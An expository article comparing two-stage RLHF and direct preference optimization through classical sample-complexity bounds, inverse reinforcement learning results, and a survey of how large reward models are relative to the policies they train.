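# Reward models as large as the policy: what classical sample-complexity results still say about preference fine-tuning

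## Preference fine-tuning and what a sample-complexity result promises

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons of the form "response A is better than response B". A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Drawing one token after another produces a response, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. Developers collect comparisons largely because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as the statistical survey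 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out.

Preference fine-tuning methods fall into two families. The two-stage method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a *reward model*, a network that gives a prompt and response a single score, and then trains the policy against that score with fresh samples. A direct method fits the policy to the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Theorists have long argued for the two-stage method on the grounds that a reward function may be simpler than the policy it explains, and simpler functions take less data to learn. This argument assumes that the reward model is smaller than the policy, which is doubtful because reward models are usually built as large as the policy.

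### One comparison from start to finish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for tips before a date at the beach. Summary A mentions that this is his first date, that he will cycle there and that he is nervous. Summary B mentions a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Suppose a human labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks A.

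To learn from this choice one needs a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.69. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.37 if the labeller picked A and 1.17 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. If the labeller picked A, this pair pushes the two scores further apart. The push is proportional to 1 − 0.69, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and with confidence hardly change it.

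Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to both summaries' scores doesn't change the result. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt. Stiennon and colleagues chose an offset by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. The labels are also noisy. In their project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so even a perfect reward model would mispredict many individual choices.

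In the second stage the policy writes new summaries and the reward model scores them. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to make high-scoring summaries more probable. They did not use the raw score, but the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Training therefore maximises expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference. This penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and discourages responses unlike those used to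 fit the reward model.

The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a later training algorithm, uses a β of 0.05 in its summarisation experiments. With that value, the score difference of 0.8 between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by e^16, which is nearly nine million. An error of 0.1 in the difference would change the odds by a factor of about seven. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but these numbers show why the reward model's accuracy matters so much.

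In this first large test, people preferred summaries from a policy trained with the method to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model ten times its size that had learned only by imitating human summaries was preferred to the references 43% of the time. Longer summaries account for some of the gain.

### Two ways to get a score out of a language model

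Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in a backbone that turns a text into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h. A final output layer then converts h into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To build an *explicit reward model*, developers remove the output layer and attach a head that returns one number:

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩,

that is, a weighted sum of the entries of h, with the weights u learned from the comparisons. The head is tiny. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, h has 4,096 entries, and so has u. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the reward model is a simple function with 4,096 adjustable numbers. Training normally changes the backbone too, as Liu and colleagues describe, and so the set of reward functions within reach is about as rich as the network allows.

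Developers commonly start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights). Stiennon and colleagues initialised both from their supervised summariser and kept them the same size. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still builds both on the same small open model, Pythia-1B, for summarisation, but its dialogue experiments use a different base model, GPT2-large, for the reward model.

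An *implicit reward model* needs no new head. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The rescaling constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward, which is high when the policy makes a response more probable than the reference does. In the running example, a policy that has multiplied the reference's odds of A over B by e^16 has an implicit reward difference of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, the same difference that the explicit model assigned.

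Putting the implicit reward into the logistic loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method. With A the preferred and B the rejected response, it reads:

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) ) ].

Minimising this loss trains the policy in one step, without sampling. Rafailov and colleagues reported that this method matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress that the two kinds of reward model can be trained from the same language model, on the same data and with the same loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

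### What the guarantee covers

A learning algorithm chooses from a *function class*, the set of functions it could return. For a neural network, this is every function that some setting of its weights can produce. R denotes the class of reward functions, Π the class of policies, and F a class of either kind. Computers store weights at finite precision, so |F|, the number of functions in the class, is finite, though enormous.

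A reward model's error is the share of comparisons it orders wrongly. *Training error* is this share on the comparisons already collected, and *true error* is the share on new comparisons from the same source. For a single reward model fixed before the comparisons are collected, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two errors differ by ε or more at 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent comparisons collected.

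That is not enough, because the learner picks its function after looking at the data. Suppose a thousand scoring functions that all guess at random are tested on 100 comparisons. Each has a true error of 50%, but the luckiest will probably get about 65 right, and a learner that picks the best performer will choose it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) presents *uniform convergence* as the remedy for this dependence on the data. Uniform convergence guarantees that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once.

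For a finite class the proof takes two lines. The chance that at least one of |F| functions misleads is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets out, the probability above grows to at most 2|F|e^(−2nε²). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in F,

|true error − training error| ≤ sqrt( (log|F| + log(2/δ)) / 2n ),

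where the logarithms are natural. Constants vary a little between texts; *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reduces the whole family to the pattern of a square root of complexity over n. For the thousand guessers, with δ at 5%, the bound allows a gap of 23 percentage points where luck produced about 15. The formula requires a loss between 0 and 1. Ranking error satisfies this, but the logistic loss has no upper limit, so theorists who want to cover it must first cap the scores.

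Solving the same relation for n gives the *sample complexity*, the number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability. Here n = (log|F| + log(2/δ)) / 2ε² examples suffice. Halving the tolerated gap ε requires four times as much data. Extra confidence requires little by comparison, since moving from a 5% risk of failure to one in a million adds only about 11 to the numerator.

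The remaining term, log|F|, is the one that matters for choosing between the two methods. Both use the same comparisons, so n is the same, and δ can be set to the same value for both. On this bound they can differ only through log|R| and log|Π|. The permitted gap grows slowly with the size of the class. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. With that many independent examples and δ at 5%, the gap is half a percentage point for a single function, 1.2 points for a class of a million, and 4.2 points for a class of 10^100. But it reaches 100 points, where the bound excludes nothing, once log|F| is about 130,000. Specifying one function in a class of that size takes about 23 kilobytes, and the class of functions that a network with billions of weights can represent is far larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a uniform convergence bound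 can be valid yet numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

A small gap does not guarantee a small error, since every function in the class might be bad. Theorems therefore often add *realizability*, the assumption that the true reward, or the optimal policy, lies in the class being searched. For one of their results, Chen and colleagues assume a strong version, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the prompt and response, and only the weights are unknown. Without realizability, one can still show that the error of the function with the lowest training error exceeds the lowest error in the class by at most twice the permitted gap, but that lowest error may itself be large. Shrinking R improves the guarantee but may exclude the true reward.

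Two further limits affect any comparison of methods. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be far more than necessary, so a smaller bound for one method does not prove that it needs fewer examples. The guarantee also applies to new preference comparisons from the same source as the old ones, but the second stage of RLHF, by design, moves the policy towards responses that the source rarely produced.

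### Demonstrations are not comparisons

The claim that rewards are easier to learn than policies comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner infers a reward from demonstrations, which are records of an expert acting well. Writers on preference fine-tuning often cite that literature and the literature on learning from comparisons as if they were the same, but the two rely on different evidence. The Reddit data contains both kinds. The original posters' summaries are demonstrations, because each shows one acceptable answer and no rejected alternative, while the labellers' choices are comparisons.

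Demonstrations determine the reward far less than comparisons do. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any set of demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning needs some extra principle to exclude it. With comparisons, a zero reward predicts that either response is equally likely to be preferred, which the data will refute if labellers have any consistent preference. Judging how well a reward explains a demonstration also requires considering what else the expert could have done, which generally means finding the best policy for that reward or computing a sum like Z(x). With comparisons the sum cancels, and fitting the reward is ordinary classification, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). The finite-class bound therefore applies directly, whereas a result about demonstrations needs its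 own argument before it can be used for RLHF.

Swamy and colleagues also point out that classical arguments usually assume a relatively simple class of rewards, while in current practice the reward model is often at least as complex as the policy. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two-stage and direct methods arrive at the same policy when the reward and policy classes match, but they cite several academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage training with fresh samples does better. The question is then why learning a reward first would help when the reward class is no smaller than the policy class.

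## The classical case: learn the reward because it is simpler than the policy

The argument for learning a reward before a policy dates from work on tasks in which the reward was plainly simpler than the policy. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy assigns an action to each state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

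Ng and Russell (2000) gave the argument its best-known wording in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they called the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task. A succinct description takes less data to learn, and a transferable one stays valid when the surroundings change. A driver who moves to another city still wants to arrive quickly and safely, but has to learn new turns. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) adds that once a learner has the right reward, standard reinforcement learning can find the policy.

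### A maze with a one-line reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used a 128 × 128 grid in its experiments. A maze of that size has 16,384 cells, and in each cell the walker can try to move in four directions. The reward is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. If only the location of the exit is unknown, the reward class R has 16,384 members and log|R| is 9.7. A policy must specify a direction for every cell, so the policy class Π has 4^16,384 members and log|Π| is about 22,700.

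Suppose that labellers compare pairs of routes of equal length, and that the learner must estimate its ranking error to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% risk of failure. A policy can rank routes too if a little randomness gives every route some probability, because routes that agree more often with its table are then more probable. In this example, which shows the classical argument at its strongest, the finite-class formula from the previous section gives about 2,700 comparisons for the reward class and 4.5 million for the policy class.

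This reduction depends on planning, however. A learner that knows the exit still needs a map of the maze and an algorithm that turns the exit into 16,384 moves. With the map, each possible exit leads to an optimal policy, so the learner could instead list those 16,384 policies and choose among them directly. The logarithm would again be 9.7. The one-line reward helps because it narrows a very large set of policies to this short list, and a learner that got the list another way would gain nothing more from the reward.

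### What Ng and Russell proved

Ng and Russell's main theorem describes every reward that is consistent with a known policy. Label the actions so that the expert always takes action a₁. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a. The value V of a state is the discounted total reward that the expert can expect from there. It equals the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state, so V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when its action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

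(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a and in every state.

This condition is linear in R, so a linear program can efficiently select one reward from the many that satisfy it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that maximises the lead of the expert's action over the next-best action, summed over states, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes the reward to zero in most states. The designer therefore adds the preference for simple rewards to the objective and sets its strength through λ.

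Listing a reward for every state is impractical when there are very many or infinitely many states. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), which leaves only d weights to learn. A third algorithm is for when the expert's policy is known only from a finite set of recorded trajectories. It looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats.

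Ng and Russell's theorem concerns a policy that the learner already knows in full. For recorded trajectories, the paper offers an algorithm and demonstrations on simple problems. It proves no finite-sample bound, so it does not show that rewards take less data to learn than policies, although authors often cite it as if it did. Nineteen years later, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) reported that no earlier work guaranteed that a reward learned from data would be correct under the true transition probabilities. Abbeel and Ng call the succinctness of rewards a "presupposition" on which reinforcement learning rests, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still use that label. It is a reasonable assumption for many tasks, but Ng and Russell did not derive it.

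### Many rewards for one behaviour

The inequality above has many solutions, among them R = 0. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate an explicit formula for all of them. If rewards may depend on the action, and leaving aside the time index, a reward is consistent with the expert exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(next state)] − A(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s],

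where V is any function of the state, A is any function that is never negative, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Even an observer who knows the expert's policy perfectly can choose V freely. "Learning the reward" therefore means learning an equivalence class, a set of rewards that all explain the behaviour equally well, and then using some rule to pick a member.

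Many rewards can make the same policy optimal, and the choice among them decides whether the reward is succinct or transferable. In the maze, the reward "1 at the exit" makes the expert's route optimal. So does a reward of 1 for each move that matches the expert's table and 0 otherwise. This second reward just restates the policy, so it needs an entry for every cell, and if someone moves a wall, it may still reward the walker for bumping into it. Comparisons determine the reward except for an offset for each prompt, which doesn't affect which response is best.

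### Bounds that count reward features

Abbeel and Ng proved the guarantee that the original paper lacked. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the discounted sums of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over trajectories, and the policy's value is w · μ. If a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, that policy's value is within ε of the expert's for every permitted w, so the learner does not need to find the true weights.

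Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. At each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The required match comes from a mixture of the policies on the list, with one chosen at random at the start of each trajectory.

Demonstrations enter only through the estimate of the expert's μ. Hoeffding's inequality controls the error for one feature, and adding up the failure probabilities over k features gives a sufficient number of demonstrations:

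m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The formula measures the reward's complexity by k, the number of features, and doesn't include the number of states. Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments used γ = 0.99, so the total reward can't exceed 100. If the policy may fall short of the expert by up to 5, with a 5% chance of a larger shortfall, the formula gives about 400,000 demonstrations for 64 features. With a separate feature for each of the 16,384 cells, which would allow any reward over cells, it gives about 176 million.

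In practice the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square blocks, gave each block one feature, and placed positive rewards in a few blocks. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the walker in a random direction. The learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere needed far more.

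The copying method was a weak baseline, though, because it could not generalize to new cells. A proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an idea of how many demonstrations it would need to cover every state the expert visits. If the expert visits |S| different states, and visits the rarest in a fraction p of its trajectories, the probability that N demonstrations miss at least one of them is at most |S|(1 − p)^N. For 16,384 cells, with the rarest visited in one of every thousand trajectories, about 12,700 demonstrations are enough to bring this probability below 5%. The reward learner had the exact transition probabilities, a planner, and features whose block boundaries matched those of the true reward.

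Abbeel and Ng also tested policies that use the same rule throughout a block. These policies have few parameters, and they did better than cell-by-cell copying when demonstrations were scarce, but they never matched the expert's performance because a single rule for each block cannot express the best route. The reward class was also small, but it contained the true reward, and planning turned that reward into a policy with different moves in different cells of the same block. This is the best evidence in the early literature for the classical argument, although the experimenters had designed the task to have a simple reward. If the features miss part of the true reward, the guarantee still holds with an extra loss that is at most proportional to the largest amount they miss in any state.

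A second experiment shows that the method depends little on recovering the reward itself. One of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In the "nice" style, the driver preferred the right lane to the middle lane and the middle lane to the left. The learned weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so the reward barely reflected the second preference, although the driving looked right.

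Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward weights that make this policy look worst relative to the expert. They require the weights to be non-negative, which assumes that more of each feature is good. With that knowledge, the learner can sometimes do better than a poor expert. When the non-negative weights also sum to one, the error in a policy's value is no larger than the largest error in any single feature. The Hoeffding step in Abbeel and Ng's proof then needs only 2 log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations, or about 6,300 in the example above instead of 400,000. The number of features still measures the complexity of the reward, but this bound grows only with its logarithm.

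### Bounds that count states

When nobody supplies features, the reward is a table, and the bounds depend on its size. Komanduru and Honorio study a problem with n states and k actions, where the reward has one entry per state. They treat the expert's policy as known and use the samples to estimate the transition probabilities. They show that O(n² log(nk)) samples suffice to find a reward under which the expert's policy is truly optimal.

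Komanduru and Honorio's proof treats Ng and Russell's condition geometrically. Each pair of a state and a rejected action defines a vector F, and a valid reward is a direction R for which F · R ≥ 0 for all these vectors. They assume that some reward whose absolute values sum to one achieves F · R ≥ β for a positive margin β. The required number of samples grows as 1/β². If the margin is zero, even a tiny error in the estimated transitions can make the problem unsolvable, and no finite number of samples is enough. Their method favours sparse rewards, because it picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the estimates with a fixed margin. But the bound still includes a factor of n², which alone is about 268 million in the maze, even though the true reward fits on one line.

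A follow-up, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), derives a lower bound of order n log n, where n is the number of states, so some dependence on n is unavoidable in this setting. Part of the reason is that the learner must estimate the transitions. In preference fine-tuning the transitions are already known, because the state is the text written so far and an action appends a token to it.

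Metelli and colleagues set a harder goal, which is to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every reward in the true set has a close neighbour in the estimated set and the other way round. They let the learner query the expert and the environment in any state it likes. For S states, A actions and tasks of H steps, they prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

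(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples in the worst case, and that querying all states equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. When S is large the expression grows as S²A, which is about a billion in the maze. Here the numbers of states, actions and steps measure the complexity of the reward, because the reward may take any value at each combination of the three. The bound applies to learners who want the whole set, and a learner who only wants to perform as well as the expert may need much less.

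Metelli and colleagues also found that restricting rewards to a smaller class can make the set of compatible rewards harder to estimate. For unrestricted rewards, a small error in the estimated transitions produces a small error in that set. This no longer holds if the reward must depend on the state alone, a restriction many authors adopt for simplicity. In their example, the expert's action makes one of two end states very slightly more likely. An estimate that errs slightly in the other direction reverses which end state must have the higher reward. The true and estimated sets of compatible rewards then differ by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the estimation error.

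*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) contains a bound with an explicit term for the richness of the reward class. It uses the covering number N, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies close to one of them. The covering number extends |F| to infinite classes. With K recorded episodes, one term of the error is of order

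H²SA · log N / K,

leaving out a further logarithmic factor. A simpler reward class reduces log N and shrinks this term in proportion. But log N multiplies the number of states and actions instead of replacing it, and another term in the same proof, of order sqrt(H⁴SA/K), doesn't contain log N at all. Abbeel and Ng escaped the number of states because they took the transitions as given and asked only for a policy as good as the expert's. A simple reward would not have achieved that on its own.

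### When the policy is the simpler object

In some tasks, the policy is simpler than the reward, which reverses the classical case. Suppose that each of the 16,384 cells in an open grid has its own payoff, with no apparent pattern, but that the best move is always east. The policy is just "always move east", while the reward needs a table with an entry for every cell. Anyone who estimates the payoffs will use most of the data to learn differences that never change a decision.

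Behaviour cloning suits such a task. It trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, as in ordinary supervised learning, and involves no reward model. A short calculation shows what it costs when the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class. Say that a policy departs from the expert on a trajectory if it would have acted differently at any point along the way. A policy that departs on more than a fraction ε of trajectories agrees with n independent demonstrations with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). Adding this up over the whole class, a learner that picks any policy consistent with the demonstrations will depart from the expert on at most a fraction ε of trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

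n ≥ log(|Π|/δ) / ε.

If rewards are non-negative, the learner loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible total reward. The formula does not involve a reward class. With four candidate policies, one for each direction, 88 demonstrations are enough to limit the loss to 5%, with at most a 5% risk of a larger loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) develops guarantees for behaviour cloning that depend in this way on the complexity of the policy class.

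In the original maze, the same formula gives about 454,000 demonstrations for a learner that considers every possible table of moves, and 254 for one that considers only the 16,384 policies planned for some exit. Both learners clone the expert without fitting a reward model, but they differ in how many policies they consider. A simple reward can reduce that number, but so can direct knowledge of what good policies look like.

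### The same argument for comparisons

Feature-counting bounds also exist for preference fine-tuning. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023) analyses a reward that is linear in known features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B is then σ(w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B))), so fitting the reward is logistic regression on differences of features. The number of features is the reward dimension, d_R.

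Suppose the policy is log-linear, with π(y|x) proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) for known features ψ, and the reference policy has the same form with weights θ_ref. The rescaling constants cancel, so the implicit reward difference between A and B is β(θ − θ_ref) · (ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)). DPO, a direct method, is therefore also a logistic regression on the same labels. Its number of weights is the policy dimension, d_P.

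The finite-class bound turns these dimensions into rates. If a computer stores each weight as one of 1,000 values, a class with d weights has 1,000^d members and a logarithm of 6.9d. The permitted gap between training and true ranking error is then, up to constants,

sqrt(d_R / n) for the reward model and sqrt(d_P / n) for the direct method.

For example, with the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, 64 reward features and 4,096 policy features, the gap is about 6 percentage points for the reward model and 47 for the direct method. The direct method would need about 4.1 million comparisons to match the reward model. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) compares the two methods for linear rewards and log-linear policies. In its bounds, too, the statistical error depends on the reward dimension d_R for RLHF and on the policy dimension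 d_P for DPO. This favours the two-stage method when d_R is much smaller than d_P and comparisons are scarce, provided that the data covers the responses the trained policy will produce.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective limits how much learning the reward first can help. The optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times e^(r/β), so a reward linear in d_R features gives a policy that differs from the reference by an exponential in the same features. A direct method whose policy class has more than d_R dimensions is at a disadvantage because it also has to consider policies that are optimal for no reward in R. If the policy dimension d_P equals d_R, the two methods have the same rate, and any advantage for the two-stage method would have to come from something other than dimension, such as a true reward that gives weight to only a few of its features.

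## How large reward models are, and what the old bounds say at that size

The classical comparison between rewards and policies assumes that the reward class is far smaller than the policy class, as it was in the maze and the log-linear example. But in preference fine-tuning, many developers choose a reward model at least as large as the policy it trains.

### The sizes that developers chose

The clearest exception is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which used a single 6-billion-parameter (6B) reward model for all its policies, the largest of which had 175B parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives two reasons. The smaller reward model saved a lot of computation, and training a 175B reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value function, the part of PPO that predicts how much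 reward a response will earn. In preliminary tests, the 6B reward model led to policies as strong as those trained with the 175B one. Neither reason depends on human preferences being simpler than the behaviour they judge. The 6B reward model was also larger than the smallest InstructGPT policy, which had 1.3B parameters.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a 52B policy trained against a 52B reward model. The preference for large reward models was soon common enough for *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) to recommend them. The survey contrasts InstructGPT's small reward model with later work, citing Meta's Llama 2, in which a reward model at least as large as the policy was often more effective because it judged responses better. It also warns that large reward models commonly overfit.

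*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) covered reward models of 9B and 32B and policies of 9B, 32B and 200B. Among recent open pipelines, the most lopsided well-documented case is NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used a 72B reward model to train policies of 8B and 14B. NVIDIA built the reward model in the standard way, by putting a linear head on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and fitted it to 82,000 preference pairs.

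Other recent projects use a language model as a judge, or generative reward model. It reads one or more responses and writes a verdict instead of using a scoring head. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) pairs a 7B judge with a 7B policy. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) uses a 72B judge to train a 7B policy that answers questions about images. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained judges from 0.6B to 14B and policies from 0.6B to 8B. The older scalar design is also still in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a scalar reward model the same size as the policy in every experiment.

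| Date | Source | Reward model | Policy | Reward size ÷ policy size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B | 1.3B | 1 |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 6B | 1.3B to 175B | 4.6 to 0.03 |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 52B | 52B | 1 |
| 2024 | Hou and colleagues | 32B (largest) | 9B to 200B | 3.6 to 0.16 |
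| Dec 2025 | Wang and colleagues | 72B | 8B and 14B | 9 and 5.1 |
| Jan 2026 | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 7B judge | 7B | 1 |
| Apr 2026 | *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 1B to 3B | 1B to 3B | 1 |
| May 2026 | *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* | 72B judge | 7B | 10 |
| Oct 2026 | Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 14B judges | 4B (in the judge-size test) | 0.15 to 3.5 |

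Developers of the leading commercial systems mostly don't publish parameter counts, so the table relies mainly on open pipelines and academic experiments. In those, the reward model is usually about as large as the policy and sometimes larger, but the very largest policies have smaller reward models. Cost probably explains much of this pattern. A reward model processes a finished response in one pass and is used only during training, while the policy must generate every token for every user. A developer who wants a small policy that is cheap to run can therefore afford a larger reward model and can often download one, but a developer training a 175B policy in 2022 had no larger model available to use.

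The premise also fails when the reward isn't learned. Nemotron-Cascade uses its 72B reward model only in the first stage of reinforcement learning. Later stages use a rule to check the final answer in mathematics and run the code in programming. These rewards are as short as the maze's "1 at the exit" and are the closest modern equivalent of the classical case. But a programmer writes them, so no comparisons are needed to learn them and the bound does not apply. Wang and colleagues trust these rewards more than the learned one in both subjects. In early experiments, accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, dropped by 2% when they left mathematical prompts in the reward-model stage.

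Reward models may also match the policy's size because developers want to start both networks from the same checkpoint, which makes their sizes equal automatically. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, reports that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. Even high-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy. A shared origin can't be essential, though. NVIDIA's policies started from Qwen3 base models and its reward model from Qwen2.5, yet training with that reward model raised the 8B policy from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

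### What a larger reward model does for the policy

If preferences were simple enough for a small network to learn fully, a larger reward model would help little. Several teams have varied the reward model's size and measured the resulting policy.

Results from before 2025 were only mildly encouraging, and they are outdated because the models were much weaker. Hou and colleagues trained a 9B policy on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. With a 9B reward model and four sampled responses per prompt, PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. A 32B reward model brought what they call modest gains, much smaller than those from using the same reward models to pick the best of several responses. When they kept the reward model at 32B and enlarged the policy, the benefit of RLHF shrank from 4.4% to 1.9%. That might mean a large policy needs a larger reward model, but a large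 policy also starts with better scores and has less left to gain.

An earlier test of reward models for Reddit summaries, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), measured only how often they agreed with GPT-3.5. Agreement was 72.6% at 2.8B and 76.7% at 6.9B. The paper puts the 1B model 35.3 percentage points below the 2.8B model, which would mean agreement of about 37%, worse than chance. The measurement is a better explanation for such a strange result than the size of the network.

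More recent experiments show larger effects. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) tests a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its result. Replacing a 1.5B version with a 7B one raised a 7B policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 73.8 to 77.6 on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and from 30.8 to 34.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A second 7B policy gained 3.4 and 3.0 points on the same benchmarks. The larger reward model was the same size as the policies, and the smaller one was about a fifth of that size.

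*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* trains a 7B policy with judges ranging from 7B to 72B. The policy starts at 69.1 on V*, a test of finding small details in images. Training with a 7B judge raises the score to 80.1, and judges of 14B, 32B and 72B raise it to 85.9, 88.0 and 90.1. The judges rank in the same order on two other image benchmarks. More than half of the V* improvement between the 7B and 72B judges comes from the step to 14B, so returns diminish, but scores keep rising with judges larger than the policy. The judges were Qwen2.5 models as released, so any advantage of the larger ones came from their earlier training and required no comparisons from this project.

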